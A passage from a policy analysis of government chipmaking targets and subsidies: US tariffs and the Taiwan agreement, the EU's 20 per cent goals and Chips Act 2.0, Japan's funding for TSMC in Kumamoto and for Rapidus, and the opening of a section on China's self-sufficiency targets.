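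This shortage means more wafers from Arizona would not automatically lead to more AI chips. Before 2028, most AI processors made there will probably still need finishing at a plant in Asia. Phone chips and ordinary processors depend less on CoWoS, so the gap matters most for AI.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempted some uses, including American data centres. He did not impose a broader chip tariff but continued to threaten one. The next day the United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement that allowed Taiwanese chipmakers to avoid such tariffs by building in America.

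Under the announced terms, a company building a fab in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 25,000 wafers a month could therefore import chips from 62,500 wafers a month tariff-free at first, and from 37,500 later. The drop gives the company a reason to start another fab as it finishes one. A company with a large plan also benefits as soon as construction begins, before it has made any chips there. The strength of the incentive depends on the tariff that companies expect to pay without the allowance, and an exemption for data centres removes much of that cost for AI chips.

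The agreement also includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Taiwan's government is to back the second sum with credit guarantees. Both sums are ceilings or commitments, and companies have not spent the money yet.

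Commerce described TSMC's extra $100 billion as a result of the agreement. Wei thanked the administration but attributed the investment to demand from American customers, and said the schedule would depend on the market. Both may be true, because the tariff threat could give TSMC a reason to announce more American fabs while the pace of building depends on customers' orders. That would explain why the announced sum has grown from $65 billion to $265 billion since early 2025 while TSMC has brought forward only the fabs with clear demand.

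### The 40 and 50 per cent goals

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, now gives higher figures than Raimondo did. According to The Independent, he said at the ceremony on 4 December 2026 that when Trump took office American fabs supplied under 2 per cent of the most advanced chips used in the country, and that this share was on its way to 40 and then 50 per cent. In January 2026 he had used 40 per cent to mean the share of Taiwan's chip supply chain that he wanted to move to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that this was impossible.

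The December figures refer to chips used in America, while Raimondo's 20 per cent referred to world production. Converting one into the other requires the American share of world use. If the United States exports none of the chips it makes, then:

share of world production = share of American use made at home × American share of world use

If Americans use half of the world's leading-edge chips, Lutnick's 40 per cent equals Raimondo's 20 per cent of world production, and his 50 per cent equals 25 per cent. If they use a third, his goals amount to only 13 and 17 per cent. The new goals are therefore not necessarily more ambitious than the old one, even though the percentages are at least twice as high.

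If Americans use half of the world's chips, as assumed above, the middle case for 2030 would cover about 28 per cent of American use and the high case about 44 per cent. Exports would lower both figures. The figures also depend on what officials count as American use, since a chip made in Phoenix may go into a phone assembled in Asia, and an American cloud company may install its AI processors in a data centre abroad.

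## The European Union's 20 per cent targets

The European Union has twice set a target of making about a fifth of the world's chips. It missed the first, announced in 2013. The second, due in 2030, covers only the most advanced chips, and the European Commission's forecast suggests the EU will miss it too. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and targets but has little money for factories. Member states pay most of the subsidies, and they need the Commission's permission because EU law restricts national aid to companies ("state aid").

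### The 2013 strategy

Europe made just under 10 per cent of the world's chips in 2011 and used more than 20 per cent, according to the European Commission's *A European strategy for micro- and nanoelectronic components and systems* (2013). The Commission wanted European production to be "closer to its share of world GDP" within a decade. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, wanted "to double our chip production to around 20% of global production" and to make more chips in Europe than the United States made at home, according to Evertiq's *EC proposes industrial strategy for electronics* (2013).

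The chief executives who advised the Commission accepted a goal of doubling the value of European production by 2020–2025, according to the Electronic Leaders Group's *A European Industrial Strategic Roadmap for Micro- and Nano-Electronic Components and Systems*. But the Commission expected the world market to keep growing by at least 5 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over ten years. At that rate, doubling European output would have raised Europe's share only from 10 to about 12 per cent.

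European capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but the EU's share of world capacity fell from about 10 per cent in 2013 to about 9 per cent in 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). These figures imply that world capacity grew by roughly 80 per cent. With the same growth elsewhere, Europe would have needed about four times its original capacity to reach 20 per cent.

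The target never had the funding it needed. The industry group thought that attracting more than €200 billion of investment would take €50–60 billion of public support. EU and national budgets were to supply €8.9 billion, and most of the rest was supposed to come as loans from the European Investment Bank. European companies accounted for about 4 per cent of the world's capital spending on chips in 2010, and their share was no higher at the end of the decade.

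### What the 2030 target covers

The Commission proposed the second target in March 2021, in a policy paper called the Digital Compass. Parliament and the member states wrote it into the Digital Decade decision of December 2022. The target is for production of "cutting-edge semiconductors in the Union" to reach at least "20 % of world production in value" by 2030, and that production must comply with EU environmental law. The Digital Compass defines cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nm, which is much stricter than the American EUV test.

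The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims more vaguely for "a growing global share in manufacturing" by 2030, in line with the Digital Compass, and sets no target values for its own programmes. The programmes have three pillars: research and pilot production lines, a framework for approving state aid to new plants, and a system for monitoring shortages. Commission staff wrote in a paper published after the Act was proposed that the 20 per cent target would be the measure of its success.

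The Commission said the target would double Europe's share from 10 per cent. The European Court of Auditors found that this starting figure measured the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU across the whole supply chain, not the EU's share of production. In 2020 only two companies made 5 nm chips, in Taiwan and South Korea, so the EU's share of production below 5 nm was zero. The auditors add that the EU could make nothing finer than 22 nm that year. They overlook Intel's plant in Ireland, which was already making 14 nm processors, but this doesn't affect their main point.

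### The auditors' report

The audit covered May 2013 to July 2024. The auditors visited Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, studied ten projects, and interviewed officials and 14 of the largest recipients of public money: eight chipmakers, two equipment makers and four research organisations. This sample gives a good picture of where the money went, though smaller companies may have had different experiences.

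The European Court of Auditors puts the EU's share of the "global market value chain" at 9.9 per cent in 2019 and 9.8 per cent in 2022, and cites a forecast of 11.7 per cent for 2030 that the Commission published in July 2024. The forecast does not measure the same thing as the 20 per cent target, although news reports usually compare the two. According to a footnote in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the proposal to replace the 2023 Act, these figures count design software, equipment and materials as well as chips, and only the revenue of companies with EU headquarters. ASML's sales therefore raise the EU's share, although most of its EUV machines go to fabs in Asia and the United States. A fab in Germany that belongs to TSMC probably adds nothing. The target refers to cutting-edge chips made in the EU, and the EU's share of those must be far below 9.8 per cent.

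The auditors estimate that the EU would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to reach the target. They cite a projection that world chip revenue will rise from $600 billion in 2022 to $1 trillion in 2030. On that projection, European revenue would have to reach 3.4 times its 2022 level to raise the EU's share from 9.8 to 20 per cent, and would have to double even to reach the forecast share of 11.7 per cent. The market has since outgrown the projection, and the European Commission now cites a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. Reaching 20 per cent of that market would require European revenue to grow more than fivefold from its 2022 level.

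The Chips Act was supposed to bring in at least €86 billion by 2030, half of it private. The Commission managed about €4.5 billion of this (5 per cent) and had no mandate to coordinate the rest. It didn't know how much the member states were paying out, and it tracked new plants partly through press releases. According to the European Court of Auditors, two chip companies in the Netherlands received €3.1 billion in corporate tax reductions between 2018 and 2022, about €620 million a year, while EU funding for the entire Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year.

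€86 billion was also too little to reach 20 per cent. ASML estimated in 2022 that holding an 8 per cent share of world production would take about €63 billion of capital spending by 2030, and that a 20 per cent share would take €251 billion. Interpolating linearly between the two, €86 billion would pay for a share of 9 to 10 per cent. ASML sells chipmaking machines, so it has a reason to give high estimates, but a count of the fabs needed leads to a similar conclusion. If the world starts 975,000 leading-edge wafers a month in 2030, as in the middle case for the American target, a 20 per cent share would be 195,000. That would take eight fabs the size of TSMC's first in Arizona, or ten if European output comes on top of the 975,000. At €20 billion each, a price the Commission uses as an example, they would cost €160 billion to €200 billion.

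Public money seems to be attracting less private money than it did. For the 14 recipients in the sample, each euro of approved public funding came with about €2.65 of the companies' own money in 2014–2020 and €1.53 from 2021 to June 2024. The auditors also warn of "deadweight", meaning subsidies for plants that companies would have built anyway.

The Commission was following 29 investments, of which 13 could count as "first-of-a-kind" plants, the category the Chips Act created for state aid. Only two of the 13 would make chips below 5 nm, and the chipmaker behind both had put them on hold. A new fab takes four to five years to build, so any plant approved in 2025 would start production around the deadline at best. None of the three countries the auditors visited had worked out its own contribution to the 20 per cent target. Chipmakers and officials told the auditors that they regarded the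 target as an aspiration.

The auditors asked for an urgent "reality check" in 2025. The European Commission (2025) accepted the request only in part and postponed the check to the formal review of the Act, due in September 2026. It promised to reassess the 20 per cent target by June 2026 "with a view to potentially revising it". It also replied that the Act, which was meant to double the EU's market share, had already brought about more than €80 billion of investment in chip manufacturing, "thereby contributing to maintaining or maybe even increasing" that share.

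### Magdeburg and Dresden

The auditors do not name the company that had put the two projects on hold, but it was almost certainly Intel. In March 2022 Intel announced two fabs in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, costing €17 billion. They were to make chips of its "angstrom" generation, meaning 2 nm and below, from 2027. By June 2023 the planned investment had grown to more than €30 billion, and the German government had agreed to pay about €9.9 billion of it. In September 2024 Intel, which was losing money and cutting jobs, postponed the project for two years. In July 2025 it cancelled Magdeburg, along with a packaging and testing plant in Poland. The Commission had never approved the German aid, so Germany did not pay the €9.9 billion.

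Magdeburg was the EU's only real prospect of a large new source of cutting-edge chips by 2030. Its loss may also explain why the Commission spoke of more than €80 billion of investment in 2025, while the 2026 proposal gives "over EUR 52 billion" for production plants under way. The difference is close to the cost of Magdeburg, although the two totals may not cover the same things.

TSMC's project in Dresden has gone better. The company announced it in August 2023 as a joint venture, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC). TSMC holds 70 per cent, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which sell or use chips for cars and industry, hold 10 per cent each. The fab is expected to cost more than €10 billion, and the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid in August 2024. TSMC planned to start production by the end of 2027 and reach full capacity of 40,000 wafers a month in 2029.

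The Dresden fab will have more wafer capacity than TSMC's first Arizona fab, but it will use 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes, which TSMC had in volume production in Taiwan a decade or more before the fab's planned opening. It therefore adds nothing to the 2030 target, under either the European or the American definition of the leading edge. Germany is paying about half the cost, a far larger share than any American grant covers, for chips made on much older processes. This spending is easier to defend as a way to protect the car industry's chip supply than as a step towards the 20 per cent target.

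### How much of the new capacity could make AI chips

When the auditors finished their work, the Commission had approved aid for four first-of-a-kind plants, worth €10.2 billion.

| Plant | State aid | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Dresden | €5.0bn | Logic chips, 28/22 and 16/12 nm |
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, Crolles (France) | about €2.9bn | Low-power logic chips, down to 18 nm |
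| STMicroelectronics, Catania (Italy) | about €2bn | Silicon carbide power chips |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania (Italy) | €0.3bn | Silicon carbide discs for power chips |

None of the four will have EUV machines. Power chips control electric current in cars and chargers and can't run an AI model. The logic plants could make small AI processors, such as those that recognise objects in a car's camera image.

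Dresden's most advanced process could produce a chip for training AI models, but a very outdated one. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI processor in 2017, was made on TSMC's 12 nm process and performed up to 125 trillion operations a second on 300 watts. The H100, made on a 4 nm-class process five years later, performs about 990 trillion on 700 watts, or 3.4 times as many per watt. Some of this gain comes from better design rather than finer manufacturing, but a data centre full of 12 nm chips would still need several times the electricity for the same training run, so no company with access to newer chips would choose them.

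The plant with the clearest link to AI is for packaging chips. In December 2024 the Commission approved €1.3 billion of Italian aid for Silicon Box, a Singaporean company, to build the plant in Novara. The processors and high-bandwidth memory for an AI unit would still have to come from abroad.

The EU has one fab that uses EUV machines, Intel's plant in Ireland, which has made chips on the Intel 4 process since September 2023. Intel used to call this process 7 nm, so whether it falls under the EU's 5 nm threshold depends on which label is used. The plant makes processors for Intel's own products, and Intel decided to build it years before the Chips Act.

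### The Chips Act 2.0 proposal

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2023 Act. In its evaluation of that Act, the Commission admits that Europe's dependence has not yet materially improved, as the loss or delay of large projects shows.

The 20 per cent target barely survives. The European Commission writes that the new Act should help the EU "deliver on its 2030 target", but proposes no new figure and leaves the old one to a separate review of the Digital Decade programme, planned for the same month. The phrase "growing global share in manufacturing" remains, but without the 2030 date it had in the 2023 Act. The Commission would judge the new Act partly by the EU's share of world production, but does not say what share would count as success.

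The timetable for new plants is a better guide to the Commission's expectations. Its highest priority is an "open foundry" for leading-edge chips, which would also stack and package them. Pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033, and volume production would come later, so even this project can't contribute to the 2030 target.

#### Which projects qualify

Two kinds of project would get special status. The first is the first-of-a-kind project, renamed a "European semiconductor technology initiative". It must bring something new to the EU in the way chips are made or in the product itself, but the process can be an old one. Better energy efficiency or a new substrate material may be enough. The Commission would widen the category in two ways:

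- It would cover the whole supply chain, including equipment, materials, packaging, circuit boards and design linked to manufacturing.
- A project similar to one that already exists in the EU could still qualify if it reduces an excessive dependence on imports.

The second change makes the term "first-of-a-kind" somewhat inaccurate, but it is sensible, because a second European source of a scarce chip may improve security more than something new that nobody needs.

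The other kind is the "strategic project", which must involve cross-border cooperation and strengthen European technology. The open foundry would be one, and the Commission mentions memory and chip design as other candidates. Strategic projects could receive money from the EU budget. First-of-a-kind plants would continue to depend mainly on national aid, which the Commission would still assess case by case.

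Both kinds would get permits within 12 months. The Commission calculates that design and permits take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries. If a year's delay adds 5 per cent to the cost of a project, the extra 7.5 months add about 3.1 per cent, or €625 million for a €20 billion fab, a substantial sum but small compared with the subsidies. In return, the plants would have to put priority orders first in a declared shortage, even if that meant breaking other contracts.

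The rules favour "domestic" companies, a term that also includes companies from countries that have agreements with the EU on access to public contracts. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have joined the main one, the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, but China has not. TSMC and Intel would therefore probably qualify, although strategic projects have stricter rules on who can take part.

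#### Creating demand

The 2023 Act mostly subsidised supply. The Commission now also wants to raise demand, because its evaluation found that new European plants might otherwise be underused. It proposes a forum where chip buyers state their needs, support for joint purchases by public bodies, and "grand challenges" that fund the development of particular technologies. Public buyers of critical equipment could ask bidders where their chips come from and favour those with a second, European source. These requirements would be voluntary at first. If that were not enough, the Commission could make some declarations compulsory, and could order companies in exposed industries to diversify their suppliers or hold stocks.

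For AI chips, the Commission is counting on a separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to bring more data centres to Europe. More data centres would increase demand for AI processors, but that helps a European foundry only if the companies that design them choose to have them made there. Nvidia has little reason to move orders from TSMC to a plant with no track record. A government commitment to buy processors made in Europe would be a stronger incentive, but the proposal does not include one.

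In January 2026 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal watchdog for new laws, rejected the first version of the impact assessment, partly because the Commission had not made clear how much independence it wanted for which chips. The board accepted a revised version in March with reservations, but found that the Commission had not explained how the supply and demand measures would work together, or properly analysed the risk of wasting money.

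The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) compares three options: keeping the 2023 Act, improving general conditions such as research funding and permits, and adding strategic projects with EU money. Under the second option, the EU would rely on foreign companies to bring leading-edge production to Europe. The Commission chose the third option, and its reluctance to rely on a foreign company's investment plans again is understandable after Magdeburg.

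#### Budget and negotiations

The proposal comes with very little money. The Commission asks for about €70 million for a platform where companies would share information about supply risks, plus some staff. It can request funds for strategic projects and the enlarged research programme only under the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034. The member states and Parliament negotiate that budget separately, so the open foundry has no budget even though it has a target date.

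Parliament and the member states' governments must also agree on the regulation itself. Ministers from all 27 countries called for a new Chips Act in September 2025, so the need for one is not in dispute. The first Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the second would enter into force in January 2028, when the new budget begins.

### Leading-edge fabs or existing strengths

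The negotiations reflect a disagreement that dates back to at least 2013. One side wants Europe to make leading-edge chips, while the other would rather spend the money on chipmaking equipment and on chips for cars, factories and power systems, where European companies are already strong. In 2013 the European Commission estimated that Europe made about half of the world's automotive electronics, 40 per cent of its electronics for energy and 35 per cent of those for industrial automation. The new proposal would support both, which postpones the choice until there is a budget to divide.

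The case for leading-edge fabs rests on the EU's dependence on foreign chips. Nearly all its AI processors are designed in the United States and made in Asia, and either could cut off the supply. A fab on EU territory would be subject to EU law, and in a crisis the Commission could direct its output. Supporters can also argue that waiting makes entry harder, since each new process costs more and builds on experience with the last.

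Sceptics reply that European industry hardly uses such chips. In a 2022 Commission survey, the 43 companies that answered expected most of their demand up to 2024 to be for chips of 65 to 90 nm. The European Court of Auditors points out that the pandemic shortages, which cut German car production to its 1975 level, did not involve cutting-edge chips. A 2 nm fab would not have helped then, or in late 2025, when a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, left carmakers short of parts that often cost a few cents.

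The survey is weaker evidence now than it was in 2022. It was done before the AI boom and asked companies about the next two years, and the companies that make cars and machines do not build AI data centres. Europe's need for leading-edge chips has surely grown since. But one fab of 25,000 wafers a month would be less than 3 per cent of world leading-edge capacity in 2030, and it would still depend on imported memory. It would offer some protection in an emergency but would not make Europe independent.

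The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. The auditors examined two EU-funded research projects, led by a Dutch equipment maker, on machines for making chips at 5 nm, 3 nm and beyond. Both projects delivered results, and fabs outside the EU now use most of the resulting equipment. Judged by a production target, the EU spent money helping its competitors. But the projects also made those competitors more dependent on a European supplier, and that may be worth more than a small share of production to a government worried about being cut off.

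Building on Europe's strengths in older chips is also risky, because China supplies more than 30 per cent of the EU's imports of mainstream chips and is expanding production. European plants for these chips could face falling prices just as they open. Still, they have customers nearby and companies that know the business. A leading-edge foundry in Europe would start with neither, and Samsung's experience in Texas and Intel's in Ohio suggest that a fab without committed customers gets delayed even with a generous subsidy. It would make sense for the EU to secure committed customers before it pays for the open foundry, and to drop the 20 per cent figure, which has not helped it decide what to build.

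## Japan's support for Rapidus and TSMC

Japan is paying for both of the options that divide Europe. It subsidises TSMC on the southern island of Kyushu, where the company began by making the older chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy. It also funds Rapidus, a company on the northern island of Hokkaido that was founded in 2022, has never made a chip for sale and plans to start at 2 nm. The government has committed about twice as much to Rapidus as to TSMC.

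| | Rapidus, Chitose | TSMC, first Kumamoto fab | TSMC, second Kumamoto fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | up to ¥2,454bn | up to ¥476bn | up to ¥732bn (old plan) |
| Government's share | about 94% of funds committed so far | about 40% of capital cost | about 40% of capital cost (old plan) |
| Process | 2 nm | 22–28 nm | 3 nm |
| Volume production | Planned by March 2028, but later for AI chips | Since late 2024 | Planned for December 2028 |

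### Sales targets in yen

Japan's industry ministry, METI, wants domestic chip sales to reach ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040, up from ¥5 trillion in 2020. METI has defined these sales inconsistently. In February 2026 it counted the chip-related sales of companies that make chips in Japan, which could include chips those companies make abroad. In April it counted sales of chips made in Japan.

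Japan's targets are in yen, so it can't miss them merely because other countries build faster. METI also doesn't have to define the leading edge. But Japan could meet a yen target while its share of the world market falls. In 2020, Japanese sales of ¥5 trillion were about 10 per cent of a ¥50 trillion world market. METI expects that market to pass ¥140 trillion in 2030, so tripling Japanese sales would raise the share only to about 11 per cent.

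Even that may be too high. The industry body JEITA, in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026), expects the world market to reach $1 trillion in 2026, which forecasters had predicted for 2030. If the market grows to $1.6 trillion by 2030, as in the forecast the European Commission now uses, ¥15 trillion would be about 6 per cent of it at an exchange rate of ¥159 to the dollar. The 2040 target of ¥40 trillion is more ambitious, at about 15 per cent of the market if it keeps growing at the rate METI expects for 2030–35.

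A weak yen and higher memory prices also make the targets easier to reach. The dollar cost about ¥107 in 2020 and ¥159 in April 2026. If Japanese companies priced all their chips in dollars, the change in the exchange rate alone would have raised ¥5 trillion of sales to ¥7.4 trillion, almost a quarter of the increase needed to reach the 2030 target.

To pay for all this, the cabinet promised in November 2024 at least ¥10 trillion in support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 (Japan's fiscal years begin in April). About ¥6 trillion is for grants and research contracts, and the rest is for equity and loan guarantees. By April 2026 the ministry had budgeted ¥3.3 trillion, counting the draft budget for fiscal 2026.

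### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC's Japanese subsidiary, JASM, has Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority shareholders. METI approved a subsidy of up to ¥476 billion for its first fab in June 2022 and up to ¥732 billion for the second in February 2024. At the exchange rates of the time, each sum was about two-fifths of the eligible capital cost. In return, TSMC must keep the fabs in production for at least ten years.

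The first fab entered volume production in late 2024, as planned. TSMC has told investors that the fab's yield is very good, without giving a figure. But TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) describes weak orders for car chips, and in October 2026 METI approved a smaller plan for the first fab. TSMC will make 45,000 wafers a month there instead of 55,000, and will drop the 12–16 nm chips, the most advanced in the original plan.

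TSMC has changed its plans for the second fab much more. The fab was going to make chips at 6 nm and above from late 2027. In February 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that it would use the 3 nm process instead. Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the change to "strong demand driven by AI".

METI approved the change on 16 October, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). Production is now due to start in December 2028, with a first-phase capacity of 6,000 wafers a month, down from 48,000. Taiwan's economy ministry had approved 15,000 wafers a month in March, as Tseng reported for Focus Taiwan, so TSMC probably intends to add the other 9,000 later.

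How much it adds depends on how much Japan pays. METI has included the subsidy in its budget request for fiscal 2027 but has not announced a new amount. If METI gave the old maximum of ¥732 billion for the first phase alone, it would pay ¥122 million for each wafer of monthly capacity, eight times as much as under the old plan. A 3 nm line needs far more expensive equipment, but Japan was originally paying for a large supply of chips for its own industries and is now negotiating over a small supply of chips designed mostly by foreign companies.

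The Kumamoto project has probably helped the region. Chip output in Kyushu has risen by 60 per cent since TSMC announced its expansion, according to *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026), although local suppliers have won only a limited share of the extra spending. Other chipmakers in Kyushu were expanding too, so TSMC accounts for only part of the increase.

### Rapidus and its funding

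Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and MUFG Bank founded Rapidus. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, to learn the 2 nm technology that IBM had developed. Japan's government is paying to create a new manufacturer, whereas the VLSI project of the 1970s left production to established companies.

Most of Japan's support for Rapidus goes through research contracts. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) lists annual ceilings that rose from ¥70 billion in fiscal 2022 to ¥802.5 billion in fiscal 2025. The ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion in April 2026, which brought the total to ¥2,354 billion. The state also bought ¥100 billion of shares in February, so Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) puts all support at up to ¥2,454 billion, or about $15 billion. That is nearly twice Intel's grant under the American CHIPS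 Act.

In February, 32 private companies invested ¥167.6 billion in Rapidus, more than the ¥130 billion it had sought. The state still accounts for about 94 per cent of the combined public and private funding.

The government's share of Rapidus's funding should fall if the company's plan works. Rapidus expects to spend about ¥4.2 trillion on 2 nm research and production and at least ¥3 trillion on the next generation, 1.4 nm. Planned government research contracts and cash purchases of shares would cover about 40 per cent of this. The company hopes to raise ¥1 trillion in private equity and more than ¥2 trillion in private loans, and to cover the rest from sales. But the state may guarantee the loans, and if it guaranteed ¥2 trillion of them, taxpayers would bear the risk on about two-thirds of the spending.

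For now the government has kept its voting rights in Rapidus at 11.5 per cent, so that managers can decide quickly and customers don't worry about political interference. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving the company. If Rapidus gets into serious trouble, the government can convert its non-voting shares and gain up to 40 per cent of the votes, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). METI wants that figure to reach two-thirds or close to it as the government buys more shares.

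Rapidus's accounts make its business look healthier than it is. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2025 Financials Unveiled* (2026) gives sales of ¥147.4 billion in 2025 and a loss of only ¥375 million. Rapidus had no commercial production that year, so nearly all of those sales were presumably payments for government research.

### From a working transistor to a product

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and by July had made a working 2 nm transistor. Its "gate-all-around" design surrounds the channel on every side with the gate, the part that switches the current. This reduces leakage but is harder to make than earlier designs. Making a processor is much harder than making a single transistor, because billions of transistors must work at once.

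Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor, is a good intermediate test because it packs many very small transistors together. Rapidus has reportedly failed to make a working SRAM cell, which it was due to do by the summer of 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). The company replied that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, EconoTimes reported on 11 November (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

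Three weeks later, Rapidus postponed part of that plan. Some chips will still enter production by March 2028, but others will wait until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). The delay concerns the process design kit, the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular fab. Rapidus had planned to offer a standard kit for cars and robots and a high-performance kit for AI data centres by March 2027. The standard kit could now be ready in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026).

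A Rapidus spokesperson blamed the delay on customers' rising technical requirements, but that is probably only part of the reason. Nikkei also reported problems with production technology and slow progress on memory cells, according to Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). Standard chips also need SRAM, so if the memory problem lasts, splitting the design kit in two won't let Rapidus meet the March 2028 date.

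Neither Rapidus nor METI publishes yield figures. The ministry withholds such details to protect the company's competitive position, which is a normal commercial reason, but taxpayers must then rely on the ministry's own judgement. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (April 2026) described the research as on schedule. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, was more cautious, comparing the company to a climber at the first of ten stages up a mountain.

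### The dispute over Rapidus

Critics point out that Rapidus has never made chips in volume, so it has had little chance to learn by doing. By the time it can offer AI customers a suitable process, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips for at least two years.

Rapidus also lacks committed customers. In April it was talking to more than 60 companies, about ten of which had reached the stage of a rough price quote. But in July *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that none had committed to buying in volume. The state is trying to create some demand. *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (gmt8press, 2026) reports up to ¥76 billion for Fujitsu and IBM Japan to develop AI chips that they are expected to have Rapidus make. In February 2026 Fujitsu became the first recipient of Broadcom's 2 nm processor, well before Rapidus could have made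 it.

A small fab also has to spread its fixed costs over few wafers. If Rapidus depreciates its planned ¥1.6 trillion of 2 nm production investment over five years, the charge is ¥320 billion, or about $2 billion, a year. That is about $33,000 a wafer at 5,000 wafers a month, and about $6,700 at 25,000 a month. If its wafers sold for $20,000, the price assumed for TSMC's newest processes in the estimate for the American target, Rapidus would have to sell about 8,400 a month to cover depreciation, before paying for wages, materials and research.

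Rapidus says it is not trying to match TSMC's volume. Chipmakers usually process wafers in batches at some stages, but Rapidus plans to process them one at a time throughout. This would let it collect data on each wafer, use the data to adjust how it processes the next, and return test chips to the designer sooner. Koike says the market is moving towards this model and he will keep prioritizing speed over volume.

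Fast turnaround should help Rapidus improve its yield too. An engineer who gets results in two months instead of four can try six changes a year instead of three. The speed could also suit start-ups and companies that need small numbers of custom chips. But machines that handle one wafer at a time generally process fewer wafers an hour, so customers would have to pay more for faster delivery. The largest buyers of AI chips need volume and seem less likely to pay that premium.

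METI's strongest commercial argument is that demand will exceed supply. Its *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要* forecasts that world supply of 2 nm chips will fall 10 to 30 per cent short in 2030. Rapidus itself made that estimate in 2025, although METI says other analyses agree. In a market of 300,000 wafers a month, the shortage would be 30,000 to 90,000. METI's April slides have since cited reports that TSMC may add 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in Taiwan and that Samsung might raise its Texas fab from 20,000 to 50,000. Together, these additions could fill most or all of the gap, unless demand has also grown. It probably has, but Rapidus can benefit only if its process works while the shortage lasts.

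Supporters also see Rapidus as insurance against a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan, because it would give Japan a 2 nm fab that doesn't depend on TSMC's engineers or decisions. The government is paying for a packaging line at the same site, and separately for Micron to make memory chips in Hiroshima, so Japan could eventually make more of the parts of an AI unit at home.

This is a better argument than the commercial one, but it also depends on customers. A company can't send a TSMC design to Rapidus in an emergency, because adapting it would take years. Rapidus would therefore protect mainly the companies that had already chosen it. TSMC's second Kumamoto fab could take over 3 nm production from Taiwan much more easily, but it may make only 6,000 wafers a month and would still depend on a company headquartered in Taiwan.

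### Results to watch for in 2027 and 2028

Rapidus is supposed to release its design kit and meet a target for defects on its pilot line by the end of March 2027. The defect target is secret, so working SRAM and a usable standard design kit would be better public evidence of progress. METI's outside experts review the research each year before the next payment. If Rapidus still can't make working SRAM by the March 2027 deadline, the government would have good reason to stop funding it before guaranteeing large private loans.

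Rapidus might be able to claim a production start by March 2028 with only a few hundred simple chips. Stronger evidence would be steady monthly output, the yield on a customer's actual product and repeat orders. At least one large order should come from a company that Japan has not paid to design the chip. Private lenders' terms will also be useful evidence, because a bank that accepts part of the risk has more reason to examine the yield than one with a full state guarantee.

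The deciding year for AI is 2028. The high-performance kit is due around then, and METI quotes a UBS forecast that 2 nm products will make up 70 to 90 per cent of Nvidia's platforms that year. If AI chip designers complete designs for Rapidus and book several thousand wafers a month, the company could have a viable niche. If the kit is delayed again, those designers will probably commit to TSMC or Samsung for another generation. TSMC's Kumamoto plant should start making 3 nm chips in December 2028. Starting on time would give Japan a small but proven source of leading-edge chips, and would make further spending on Rapidus harder to justify if that company still had no large customer.

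## China's self-sufficiency targets and its AI chip production

China, like Japan, is trying to make its own leading-edge chips while it expands production of older ones. It is spending far more than Japan, but its chipmakers can't buy EUV machines. Its best-known targets are 40 per cent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. By the most consistent measure, fabs in China made chips worth about 18 per cent of the country's consumption in 2025. Even so, Chinese companies had a third of the world's capacity for older logic chips by 2023, and Huawei plans to make hundreds of thousands of AI processors without EUV.

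### The documents behind the targets

*Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year manufacturing plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for the country to secure its own supply of 40 per cent of "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The passage covers parts for aircraft, power equipment, trains and household appliances, among other things, and gives no separate figure for chips.

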